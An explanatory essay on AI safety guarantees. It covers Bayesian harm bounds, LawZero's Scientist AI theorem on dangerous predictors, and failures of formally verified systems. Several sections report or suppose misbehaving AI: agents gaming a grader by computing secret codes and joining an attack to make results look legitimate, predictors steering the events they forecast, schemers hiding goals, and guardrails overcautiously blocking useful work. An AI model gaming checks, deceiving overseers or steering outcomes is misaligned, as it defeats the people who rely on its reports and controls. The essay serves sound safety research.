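The bound holds for every action, which matters when a capable AI chooses the actions, because it might search through thousands of them for one whose danger the guardrail underestimates. No such action exists as long as the true theory is in the set and the calculation is exact. However, the bound applies to each action separately, and small risks add up over an episode.

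### The price of the guarantee

To choose α, the developer has to know something about the prior of the true theory without knowing which theory is true. Under the prior that favours shorter theories, a true theory that takes 100 bits to describe (about a dozen letters of text) has a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. For δ = 0.01, α must then be below about 8 × 10⁻³³. A realistic theory of a town's water supply would be much longer, so α would have to be smaller still.

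With such an α, almost every theory that the data haven't flatly contradicted stays in the set. A theory that starts with the same probability as the leading one drops out only when the odds against it reach about 10³² to 1. If every observation halves its odds, that takes 107 observations. But guardrails are largely meant for rare dangers, and theories that predict them can take much longer to rule out. Suppose a theory says the supply surges in one out of every thousand minutes that the valve is open. Each open minute without a surge lowers the theory's odds by only 0.1%, so removing it would take about 74,000 such minutes, or 51 days with the valve open all the time.

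Some theories will never leave the set. One of them agrees with the leading theory about everything that has happened so far but predicts that the pipe will burst the next time the valve opens. Past data can't distinguish the two, so only a low enough prior could exclude it. At this α, the set can include theories that take about 100 bits more to describe than the leading one, which is more than enough to add a burst pipe. Theories like this could lead the guardrail to block every action, and the guarantee would still be true.

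The rule for the plausible set comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which presents a program that imitates a human and asks the human for help when its plausible theories disagree. The paper recommends setting α a few orders of magnitude below the prior of the true theory, but gives no general guidance on estimating that prior. One partial remedy is to collect data first and treat the resulting posterior as the new prior. This helps if many of the wrong theories make wrong predictions early on, but not much if each goes wrong only once, at a different time.

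The paper's own simulation is more encouraging. The program had to learn how an employee of a travel agency picks restaurants for three fussy clients, and it started with about half a million theories of the employee's choices. With α at 10⁻¹⁴, it asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 time steps, roughly 12,300 of which called for a recommendation. No client left the agency. Such a small α was practical here because the theories made different predictions about choices that the program could observe repeatedly. The theorem that limits the number of requests gave no reason to expect so few, because its limit grows with 1/α³ and is astronomically large in this case.

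Statisticians can avoid guessing the true theory's prior. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) applies the same supermartingale to problems such as estimating how many balls in an urn are green. It constructs a set that keeps every theory whose posterior is more than δ times its prior. With probability at least 1 − δ, the set contains the true theory at all times, whatever that theory's prior was. This works well for an urn with 1,000 balls, and a bad prior only makes the set wider.

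A guardrail could use the same rule, but that would make overcaution worse. The burst-pipe theory has fitted the data as well as the leading theory, so its posterior is not low compared with its own prior, and it would stay in the set no matter how many bits it took to describe. The α rule can exclude far-fetched theories because it takes their low priors into account, so it can also exclude a true theory that looks far-fetched.

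### Average or cautious bound

The posterior predictive probability of harm for the three tank theories is 0.90 × 0.0001 + 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.006. A guardrail with a 2% threshold would open the valve based on this figure or the cautious bound for α = 0.05, but would keep it shut based on the bound for α = 0.005.

The faulty-gauge theory contributes about five-sixths of the 0.006 average, even though its posterior is only 1%. The cautious bound either counts that theory in full or leaves it out, so it jumps from 0.01 to 0.5 when α falls to 0.01. It can also be less cautious than the average. With α = 0.2, only the sound valve is left in the set, and the bound is 0.0001, one-sixtieth of the average.

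For someone who accepts the prior, the average is the sensible number to weigh against the benefits. If an overflow is 100 times as bad as a minute's delay, opening the valve is worthwhile at a risk of 0.6%, and a guardrail that blocks it because of a theory with a 1% posterior wastes time. The bound is for people who trust the weights less, because it holds as long as the true theory is in the set, however the posterior is divided among the plausible theories. If α is small enough, the set also includes both a theory about harm and a theory about recorded harm, which matters if someone might tamper with the records.

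Another argument for the bound concerns AI systems that search hard for loopholes. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers an AI trained by reinforcement learning and penalised for departing from a prediction of what a human would do. A prediction that averages over all theories seldom rules out a bizarre action completely, and the optimisation can exploit this. A prediction that uses the lowest probability any plausible theory assigns to each action can rule such actions out.

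LawZero's predictor nevertheless estimates the posterior average. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe a guardrail that blocks an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the odds of harm too much. The guardrail doesn't search for the worst plausible theory, so Proposition 4.5 doesn't cover it.

### The exploding bandit

In the UAI paper, Bengio and colleagues compared the average with the two bounds on a problem small enough for exact calculation. They used a bandit, which in machine learning is a slot machine whose arms pay out differently. Theirs had ten arms, and any single payout above a fixed limit made it explode, which ended the episode. The arms with the best payouts were therefore also the most dangerous.

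Each arm had ten on-off features that the agent could see. A hidden list of ten on-off values determined which features paid. An arm's average payout was the number of features that were on in both the arm and the list, and each payout had random noise added. Each of the 1,024 possible lists was a theory, and all had the same prior. The agent had up to 25 steps, updated its posterior after each payout and tended to choose the arms it expected to pay best. A guardrail blocked every arm whose estimated chance of an explosion was above a threshold C. If it blocked all ten arms, the episode ended.

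The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails, at several values of C:

| Guardrail | Harm estimate | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | The probability under the true theory | Almost none for small C, many at C = 0.1 | Generally higher than with the average |
| Average | Posterior predictive probability | None for small C, many for larger C | Generally lower than with cheating |
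| Plausible set (Proposition 4.5) | Highest probability in the set | Few for α near 0, many for α near 1 | Low for α near 0; rises with α, until early deaths reduce it at C = 0.1 |
| Highest product (Proposition 3.3) | The cautious theory's probability | Few | Low |

With α near 0, the plausible-set guardrail rejected almost every action, even when C was fairly high. The highest-product guardrail was about as strict, although its theorem doesn't apply here because the data are not independent. For intermediate values of α, the plausible set did about as well as the average, sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward and sometimes the reverse. So the experiment gives no clear reason to prefer the bound, at least on this problem.

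It also shows how small α has to be. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so Proposition 4.5 gives no guarantee unless α is below about 0.001, and a 99% guarantee requires α below about 0.00001. At values this small, the guardrail blocks nearly everything.

In a further test, the agent chose arms at random, with no guardrail and no explosions, and the researchers checked how often the bound was at least as high as the true probability of harm. For larger α, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, the bound was usually too low when α was large. The high overall success rate came from overestimates for less dangerous arms.

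The likely reason is that a large α leaves little more than the most probable theory in the set, and early in an episode that theory is often wrong. An arm has a 50% chance of exploding when its average payout equals the limit, which the researchers set to the average payout expected from the best of the ten arms. An arm that dangerous therefore pays unusually well, and a wrong theory will tend to underestimate both its payout and its danger. Because a good score over all actions can come mostly from the harmless ones, anyone who evaluates a guardrail should check its errors on dangerous actions separately.

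All of this took place under ideal conditions, with 1,024 theories, an exact posterior and a true theory that was always on the list.

### From the theorem to a working guardrail

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their six open problems. They have no limit on how far the bound may exceed the true probability, since some simple theory may predict harm from a harmless action however much data there are. They suggest adding a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, an idea from Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). That paper's agent plans for the worst case among its most probable theories, and hands the decision to the mentor when it estimates that the mentor could do sufficiently better. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking for help tends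 to zero. For the tank, an operator could open the valve at a level that the guardrail rejects as too risky, and the next minute's reading would refute the burst-pipe theory. This requires a mentor whom people can trust with the risky cases, and Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their agent is intractable in general.

Computing the posterior is hard when the theories are all programs of a certain length. The proposed solution is amortised inference, which trains a neural network to output approximate posterior probabilities directly, so that the slow computation happens before deployment. The cautious bound also requires searching for the worst plausible theory each time the AI proposes an action. Bengio and colleagues say that approximating the set of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

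In the tank example, a program that samples 100 theories in proportion to their posteriors has a 37% chance of never drawing the faulty-gauge theory. It would then put the average at about 0.001 instead of 0.006, and the bound for α = 0.005 at 0.01 instead of 0.5, which is a much worse error. For an α of 10⁻³², ordinary sampling has no realistic chance of finding the theories that matter, so the program would have to search for them deliberately. A complete theory of the world is also too large to handle, so the researchers would like bounds that need only partial explanations, similar to the stories people tell about what could go wrong. They would also need a way to turn an ordinary-language description of harm into something with a probability.

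The remaining problem is approximation error. An AI that proposes actions might learn to find the ones whose danger the neural network underestimates. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues add a safety margin to allow for errors. If the estimate is usually within one percentage point of the exact posterior probability of harm, a guardrail meant to keep that probability below 2% should block any action with an estimate above 1%. But a trained predictor that is usually this accurate on the questions that come up in deployment can still be overconfident about rare ones.

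*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested guardrails that use a model's predictions about the consequences of an AI agent's actions, though these guardrails did not compute a Bayesian bound. Giving the predictions more influence did not steadily improve safety. Blocking actions based on the predictions helped in some cases, but the benefit varied between models and environments. Blocking could also reduce the number of tasks the agents completed, and it made them substantially more expensive to run.

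## What does the 2026 safety argument for Scientist AI prove?

The posterior bounds assume an exact posterior, but a real guardrail would use a neural network's approximation, which can have worse faults than random error. The network might acquire a goal during training and then give low estimates of harm whenever they help it reach that goal. In mid-2026, Bengio and colleagues argued in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that a certain kind of training rarely produces such a network. LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the chance as extremely small under clearly stated conditions. The theorem bounds this chance by the product of two quantities but gives no number, and the rest of the safety argument gives reasons to expect the product to be small.

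### Where a predictor could get goals

Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* traces the goals of today's models to two stages of training. Developers first train a model to imitate text that people wrote in pursuit of their own goals. They then use reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely if it led to a good result. Afterwards the model behaves as if it were still pursuing whatever the training rewarded. For example, it gives flattering answers if raters preferred them.

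Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a more serious case. OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking challenges that each required an agent to retrieve a secret code. The agents found a way to calculate the codes without doing the hacking. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the grader worked and make their results look legitimate, although the grader checked only whether the code was correct. A system with goals like these would be a poor choice for estimating risk.

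### A fixed target

In the 2026 design, the developers choose a prior and a dataset, and these determine a posterior probability for every question the predictor can receive. The training objective, or loss, measures how far the predictor's answers are from those probabilities, and it is zero only if every answer matches.

The developers mark every record in the dataset as a fact or a claim. Measurements, program outputs and proven theorems count as facts. Everything else is recorded as a statement that a particular source made, like the rewritten sentence about the flat Earth. The truth of the claim itself is a hidden variable. The predictor has to give it a probability during training, because the truth helps to explain what many different people write about the subject.

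The predictor may learn only from records like these, so it must start from random weights rather than an existing language model. The argument therefore doesn't cover LawZero's first guardrail, which LawZero plans to build by fine-tuning a language model, although Bengio and colleagues think such experiments could still provide evidence for the approach.

### Training that ignores consequences

A predictor can become more accurate by influencing the events it predicts. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team predicts that Brazil will lose, then plays badly to make sure it does. If developers scored a predictor on how its published forecasts turned out, training would reward it for making those forecasts come true.

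Bengio and colleagues therefore rule out any training signal that depends on the effects of the predictor's answers. The rule covers the objective, the way the weights change and the choice between saved versions of the network. It is strict enough that a developer who withdrew a predictor because its answers had caused trouble, and then retrained until one did better, would arguably be breaking it.

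The predictor may still learn what effects its answers would have. Developers can ask how likely an event would be if the predictor gave a certain answer, and they can add what happened after a release to the dataset for a later training run. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is an open problem.

A small example from the 2026 paper shows what the rule has to prevent. A counter moves one step left or right each turn, and the published forecast influences which way it moves. If the forecast gives a probability q between 1/4 and 3/4 of moving right, the counter moves right with probability q, so every forecast in that range is perfectly accurate. A predictor with a goal could therefore steer the counter to position +10 without losing any accuracy, by forecasting 3/4 whenever the counter is to the left of +10 and 1/4 whenever it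 is to the right.

Bengio and colleagues' formal version of the rule uses symmetry. Nothing in the prior distinguishes left from right here, so training must treat a predictor and its mirror image alike. The exact posterior, which training targets, is its own mirror image. If a predictor with this symmetry pushes the counter right at position 5, it must push it left at position −5, so it can't steer the counter to +10, which requires pushing right at both positions. But Bengio and colleagues point out that symmetry doesn't exclude a predictor that always steers the counter back to 0, because that predictor is also its own mirror image. They have not worked out how much protection symmetry gives in general, and they concede that the requirement is hard to check from a system's behaviour.

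### The guardrail and the dangerous predictor

The designers specify a harmful event H, which they can describe in ordinary language. Before the system releases an answer, the predictor estimates the probability of H if the system releases it and the probability of H if the system withholds it. The guardrail converts both to log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by α or more. (This α is unrelated to the α of the plausible set.)

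In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, then estimates that releasing this figure has a 30% chance of causing harm. Suppose the chance of harm without the answer is 1%. Answering then raises the odds of harm from 1:99 to 3:7, a factor of about 42. This is an increase of about 3.7 in log-odds, enough to block the answer at any sensible α.

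For small risks, log-odds measure relative change. Doubling a one-in-a-million risk raises its log-odds by 0.69, while going from 50% to 60% raises them by only 0.41. With α = 0.5, the guardrail would block an answer that caused the first increase and release one that caused the second. Bengio and colleagues also treat every probability below a small floor as equal to the floor, so the guardrail ignores changes below it.

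The rule assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. That may be wrong when a doctor urgently needs to know a dosage, and Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

The same network answers the question and estimates the harm, so the guardrail can be trusted only as far as the network can. The theorem is therefore about training. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its own guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a limit, A_safe, compared with withholding every answer. The comparison covers the whole deployment and uses the exact posterior's probabilities, which nobody can calculate for a realistic system.

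The definition doesn't mention goals, so by that definition a predictor that brings about H through a consistent mistake is as dangerous as one that schemes to do so.

### The theorem

A predictor with low loss can still be dangerous, because 10,000 wrong answers barely change an average over billions of questions. The proof therefore has to cover dangerous predictors at every level of accuracy. It divides the range of losses into narrow bands, so that the predictors in each band are about equally far from the posterior.

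R_shell describes networks with random initial weights. In each band, some share of them is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these shares. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the share in any band. If one in a million random networks in a band is dangerous and C_bad is 50, then at most 50 in a million of the trained networks in that band are dangerous. The theorem's premise is that one finite C_bad works for every band and every training step. Given that premise, at every step:

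P(training has produced a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The proof takes only a few lines. The predictor has to be in one of the bands, so

P(dangerous) = sum over all bands of P(band) × P(dangerous, given the band).

By the premise, the last factor is at most C_bad times the share of dangerous networks in that band before training, and that share is at most R_shell. Each term is therefore at most P(band) × C_bad × R_shell. The probabilities of the bands add up to 1, so the sum of the terms is at most C_bad × R_shell. If R_shell is one in a million and C_bad is 50, the bound is 1 in 20,000, whichever band training has reached.

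The algebra doesn't use the marking of claims or the rule about consequences. With a finite number of bands, even training that rewarded deception would normally have a finite C_bad, but it could be so large that the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative. The design of Scientist AI matters because it gives reasons to expect both factors to be small. Those reasons are not part of the proof, and the argument can fail if they are wrong.

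### How rare are dangerous predictors?

In an earlier talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that predictors with goals occupy an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors. (ELK, eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.) The 2026 paper argues that serious harm usually requires many wrong harm estimates that fit together, and that most combinations of errors don't fit together.

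The paper illustrates this with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harmful event is severe damage to the mental health of many initially healthy users. Suppose this harm requires 100 users to receive 100 safety-critical replies each, and the guardrail to misjudge all 10,000 replies as safe. If 1% of the predictors in a loss band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

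This number depends almost entirely on the assumption that the errors are independent. Suppose one predictor in 1,000 has learned the false rule that reassuring messages never hurt anyone, and that a predictor with this rule makes each of the errors with a probability of 99.99%. It then makes all 10,000 with a probability of about 37%. The share of dangerous predictors is then about 1 in 2,700, even though the rate of any single error can still be 1%. If every error has the same cause, the share is 1%. A 1% rate for single errors is therefore compatible with any share from zero to 1%.

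We should also expect shared causes. The OpenAI agents had to leave notes for one another in a shared software service to coordinate, but 10,000 answers from one network all come from the same weights, so they can share a cause without any communication. The replies in the example are also similar to one another. Developers use neural networks because what a network learns from one case carries over to similar ones, and mistakes carry over in the same way.

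Bengio and colleagues reply that the theorem does not assume independence. They present the 1% only as an illustration, and R_shell is defined as the actual share of predictors that make the whole pattern of errors, whatever the cause. They are right, so shared causes don't refute the theorem. But for the same reason, 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ is not evidence about the size of R_shell.

An appendix gives a more careful argument from geometry. It treats a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space of d dimensions, m of which matter for the harmful plan. If the arrow points in a random direction, the share of its squared length that lies in those m dimensions is m/d on average. The probability that the share is v or more, for any v above m/d, is at most

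exp(−(d/2) × D), where D = v ln(v / (m/d)) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v) / (1 − m/d)).

Suppose the average share is 1% and the harmful plan needs 2%. With a million dimensions, the probability is below 10⁻⁸⁴⁹, but with 100 dimensions the formula gives an upper bound of only 82%. So the result depends on how many ways the errors can vary independently, and shared weights could make that number far smaller than the number of questions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the exponent can collapse if the dangerous errors lie in directions that take up much of a loss band. They give a structural argument that R_shell is small, but they regard this as a conjecture, and nobody has yet established it for a specific kind of harm.

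### Does training favour them?

Counting arguments also have a mixed record in AI safety. Some researchers argue that schemers should be common among networks that do well in training, because many different hidden goals would lead to the same good behaviour. Critics reply that counting the possible networks is weak evidence of which ones training will find. In the 2026 theorem, C_bad stands for this gap between how common a kind of network is and how likely training is to find it.

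The argument for a small C_bad is that the training objective does not reward the harm that dangerous predictors would cause, and it penalises wrong estimates of harm. Questions about harm must make up at least a minimum share of the training questions. Training could then favour dangerous predictors only by accident, for example if they were easier to learn than harmless predictors with the same loss.

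Such an accident may be plausible. In a discussion of *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* on the forum LessWrong, one participant objects that developers normally make a predictor by fitting a model to past observations, which is nothing like giving a prediction task to an agent in a box. The reply is that the best-fitting model is itself likely to pursue goals, because goal-seeking systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb.

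If that is right, goal-seekers would be more common among accurate predictors than among random ones, and R_shell, C_bad or both could be large. These predictors would be dangerous only if they also underestimated harm in the right places. But a goal-seeker has a single reason to do so across thousands of questions, which is another shared cause.

### What experiments could show

Nobody can calculate R_shell or C_bad in practice. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors from different random starting points and having red-teamers search for dangerous ones among those with a similar loss. Finding many dangerous predictors within one narrow band of loss would be evidence against a claim that R_shell is tiny.

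If the red-teamers find no dangerous predictor, they learn much less than if they find one. Even 3,000 training runs without a dangerous predictor would rule out only a rate above one in 1,000, with 95% confidence, and each run would require training a complete system. The red-teamers might also fail to recognise a dangerous predictor, because its definition refers to the exact posterior.

R_shell is even harder to measure because it concerns random networks in every band, including the bands with excellent predictions. In practice, nobody will ever get an excellent predictor by drawing weights at random. Bengio and colleagues suggest using physicists' methods for sampling very rare states, but they accept that experiments alone can't certify that R_shell is small.

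The proposed test for C_bad checks whether anything the training algorithm can respond to, such as the size of the gradients, helps predict which of two equally accurate networks is dangerous. If it does, C_bad may be large. Tests like this would need trained predictors, and Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from November 2026, describes Scientist AI as still being built.

### A guarantee about how a predictor is made

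The theorem is a conditional result about the process that trains a predictor. Its probability comes from the random starting weights and the other random choices in training, so someone who receives a finished predictor can't use the theorem to find out whether that predictor is dangerous. A proof certificate, by contrast, concerns a particular system or action, and anyone with the checking program can verify it.

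The bound also applies to each training step separately, whereas Ville's inequality covers all times together. If each of 1,000 saved versions has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one is dangerous could be as high as 5%. If a developer compares the versions and then picks one, the premise about C_bad must also hold for that version.

The paper's appendix gives a weaker result that doesn't require C_bad to be small. If the predictor approaches the posterior as computation grows, its guarded deployment eventually becomes about as safe as the posterior's. The result doesn't specify how much computation is enough.

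Both results measure safety relative to the posterior, not the world. If the posterior is badly wrong about what causes harm, a predictor can let that harm happen without meeting the definition of "dangerous". Bengio and colleagues must also assume that the exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail for a whole deployment, because the risks from many individually acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable total.

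LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says it does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or more capable agents built on top of the predictor. The paper also excludes attacks through malicious prompts, groups of interacting predictors, and tampering with the prior or the data. It leaves the choice of H, the definition of harm, to the designers. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition able to withstand determined optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They can use a weaker one because H appears in the guardrail and the analysis but is never a goal for the predictor.

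LawZero also concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety for the predictor, but a guardrail that uses predictions can still interfere with useful work. In the experiments in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, constraining GPT-5.6-Terra with predictions raised one of its safety scores by 5.8 points and lowered its task-completion score by 4.7 points.

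As of early December 2026, no outside researcher appears to have published a detailed response to the theorem. Criticism of Scientist AI has mostly concerned the project as a whole. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, for example, objects that the proposal doesn't adequately address what would happen if it succeeded.

Later work by Lu and Bengio, from September 2026, proposes combining the predictor with ordinary software controls, independent verifiers and a monitor that receives copies of an agent's actions through a one-way channel. The monitor never queries the agent or changes its inputs, because a capable agent that noticed the monitoring might alter its behaviour. The software that controls the agent's tools and permissions could use evidence from these other checks to stop an action or refer it to a person, so a dangerous predictor would not be enough on its own to let the action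 through.

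## How does each assurance fail when its world model is wrong?

If a proof's world model is wrong, the proof can be valid and the system can still cause harm. Even an exact posterior can give a dangerous action a low probability of harm if none of the theories included in the calculation is true. People who rely on these assurances will notice some of these errors much sooner than others.

### A false world model

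The tank controller that reads its gauge every ten minutes keeps the level at or below 950 litres, as long as an open valve lets in at most 10 litres a minute. If the water company raises the pressure and the valve lets in 15, a tank that holds 850 litres at one reading can hold 1,000 at the next.

The theorem is still true but no longer applies to this tank, because it only states what follows if the inflow is at most 10 litres a minute. The certificate is unchanged, and a checking program would accept it again, because the program reads only the certificate and the world model and doesn't measure the actual inflow. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) lists four conditions, starting with a sound verifier, that must hold before an accepted proof guarantees a safe deployed system. The proof itself doesn't establish any of these conditions.

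Software provides good evidence of how this happens in practice, because researchers can look for faults in programs that already have proofs. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which all had machine-checked proofs. In such systems, several computers hold copies of the same data and have to keep them consistent. The researchers read the code, ran it on simulated faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs.

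Eleven of the bugs involved the layer that connects the verified code to the operating system, and they arose from developers' false assumptions about the environment it would run in. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated through UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. A single lost message could prevent one server's users from ever seeing an update. Verdi's developers assumed that one call to the operating system would return a client's whole request, and the server crashed when only part of it arrived. Nine of the 11 bugs could make servers crash or hang. The components where Fonseca and colleagues found the bugs typically had only a few hundred lines of code, a tiny fraction of everything the proofs assumed to work correctly.

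### A specification that misses the harm

Even when the world model is accurate, a proof can miss a harm that the specification leaves out. When a client of IronFleet gets no reply, it resends its request, and the server has to recognise the duplicate. Otherwise a request to add 1 to a counter may add 2. IronFleet's code did recognise duplicates, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't think the standard they had set out to prove included this property, though Fonseca and colleagues thought it did.

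*Math for AI safety* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an AI tool produces a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than a mathematician intended. The mathematician may notice this by reading the statement carefully. A definition of harm that is too weak is harder to notice, because it can work well for years under ordinary conditions.

Optimisation makes this worse. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable substitute for harm may match people's judgement in normal situations but stop matching once a system optimises against it. Suppose the tank's specification limits the gauge reading instead of the water level. The two agree as long as the gauge works, but an AI rewarded for delivering water may discover that the gauge lags when the valve opens in short bursts. It could then overfill the tank even though every action had a valid certificate. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude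 that a specification may have to be highly accurate if the system it constrains is good at planning.

### A deployed system that differs from the proved one

One of Verdi's bugs was in code generated automatically from the verified source. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a verified function on another server called itself so many times that it ran out of memory and crashed. The verification did not cover how much memory the function would use.

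A verifier may also treat the numbers in a program as real numbers, but computers usually store them with limited precision. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 16,777,216 + 1 equals 16,777,216. If a tank controller counted its inflow one litre at a time in this format, its total would stop rising at 16,777,216, although a proof about real numbers would show that the total always rises.

Sometimes the deployed program has no proof. When the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool misread the output and reported success, so it would have approved any program, including one that asserted a falsehood. The copy that the developers distributed included incompatible libraries that made the prover crash, so a user could encounter the bug without doing anything unusual.

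Fonseca and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which Yang and colleagues used randomly generated programs to test 11 compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a processor. They found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert, which has a proof that its translation preserves the meaning of a program. Several of CompCert's bugs were in a part that the proof didn't cover. Two others arose because the model of the processor left out the limit on the size of a number in one instruction. The researchers found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation stages, but they found some in the optimisation stages of every other compiler they tested.

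The distributed systems showed the same pattern. In more than eight months, Fonseca and colleagues found no errors in how the three verified systems implemented their protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. A year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems included 12 such errors. The unverified systems are larger and do more, so the totals are not comparable, but this still suggests that the proofs worked for the parts they covered. The remaining faults were where those parts met everything the proofs took for granted. For a program on a server, that boundary is a small amount of code that people can test thoroughly, but for an AI that manages a town's water supply, it includes the pipes, the weather and the residents, which people cannot test as thoroughly.

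### Proofs about the physical world

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, likes formal verification but thinks some AI safety papers claim too much for it. His main objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* is that guaranteed-safe AI moves the problem instead of solving it, because someone now has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

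Hatfield-Dodds criticizes a proposal by the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro to require proof that the products of DNA synthesis machines are safe for people. He compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since nobody knows what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Andrew Dickson, another critic, argues that current simulations show how far away such a proof is. In 2022, researchers simulated a very simple cell of two billion atoms for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus can take years to do its damage.

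In a narrower version of the proposal, a machine provably won't make certain listed pathogens. This proof needs no model of the human body, because the specification concerns only the DNA sequence, but it doesn't cover dangerous sequences that nobody has listed. A smaller world model is easier to get right, but the specification then leaves out more of the harm.

Dickson argues more broadly that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that engineers have no comparable guarantees for machines in the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the landing software, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk. He accepts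 that AI will help write proofs, but sees much less evidence that it will help with models and measurements. The proofs for the 123 software libraries fit this view, since their world model already existed.

Omohundro, a co-author of the guaranteed-safe paper, replies that engineers can design systems so that a proof is possible, so nobody needs to verify arbitrary ones. He also argues that proofs about physical systems don't require a full simulation. A physicist can prove that the energy of a frictionless pendulum stays constant, and so calculate a maximum height for its swing, without computing its path. His main example is bridges, which engineers build using precise rules and which rarely fail. If an AI designed a bridge, a computer could check a proof that the design follows those rules, so nobody would have to trust the AI.

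According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. So models of physical systems can become good enough to rely on. But the proof in Omohundro's example shows only that the design follows the rules. Confidence in the rules comes from physics, measurements and a long record of bridges, including collapses. There is no such record for superhuman AI, and nobody wants to create one for the worst harms.

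Omohundro and Dickson also disagree less than they seem to. Omohundro mainly wants to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI, for example with hardware that provably keeps its cryptographic keys secret. He does not expect to predict in detail what an intelligent system will do. Dickson doubts that anyone will soon have strong guarantees against the gravest threats, most of which involve people.

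Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a proof that covers n steps supports a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the specification will hold in the real world. For a tank model with an ε of one in a million per minute, this bound falls to about 59% after a year, so even small doubts about a model add up. Someone also has to justify the value of ε.

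They also argue that an AI can only be very dangerous if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that a world predictable enough for such plans must be predictable enough to model well. This reply is weaker than it looks, because a verifier has to rule out harm in advance from every action it approves, while an attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way.

Their last reply is that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and a world model just makes them explicit. This is true and partly answers Hatfield-Dodds. Threat modelling can also list assumptions, but unlike a proof, it can't show that the list is sufficient. With a proof, harm of the specified kind can occur only if one of the proof's assumptions is false. However, some assumptions are hidden in the mathematical language itself, as the memory limit was in Verdi,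 and explicit ones help only if someone checks them.

### The best theory on a bad list

Unlike a proof, a Bayesian predictor can revise its world model. But the theorems about the cautious bound assume that the true theory is on the predictor's list of theories. For something as complicated as a town, we should expect that the true theory will normally be missing from the list, which is called misspecification.

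Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, showed that when the truth is not among the theories considered, the posterior concentrates, under certain conditions, near the theories with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence measures how much worse a theory predicts the data than the truth does. It is the logarithm of an observation's probability under the truth minus the logarithm of its probability under the theory, averaged over the true distribution of observations. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a lead of one nat for one theory over another multiplies the odds in its favor by e, about 2.7.

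A theory's divergence covers all the data, so a large error about something rare can matter less than a small error about something common. Suppose each observation consists of a coin toss and a report of whether harm occurred. The coin is fair, and harm occurs independently with a probability of 1 in 10,000. There are two theories:

| | Chance of heads | Chance of harm | Loss from the coin | Loss from harm | Total loss |
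|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.50 | 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Theory A | 0.50 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.00036 | 0.00036 |
| Theory B | 0.52 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00080 | 0 | 0.00080 |

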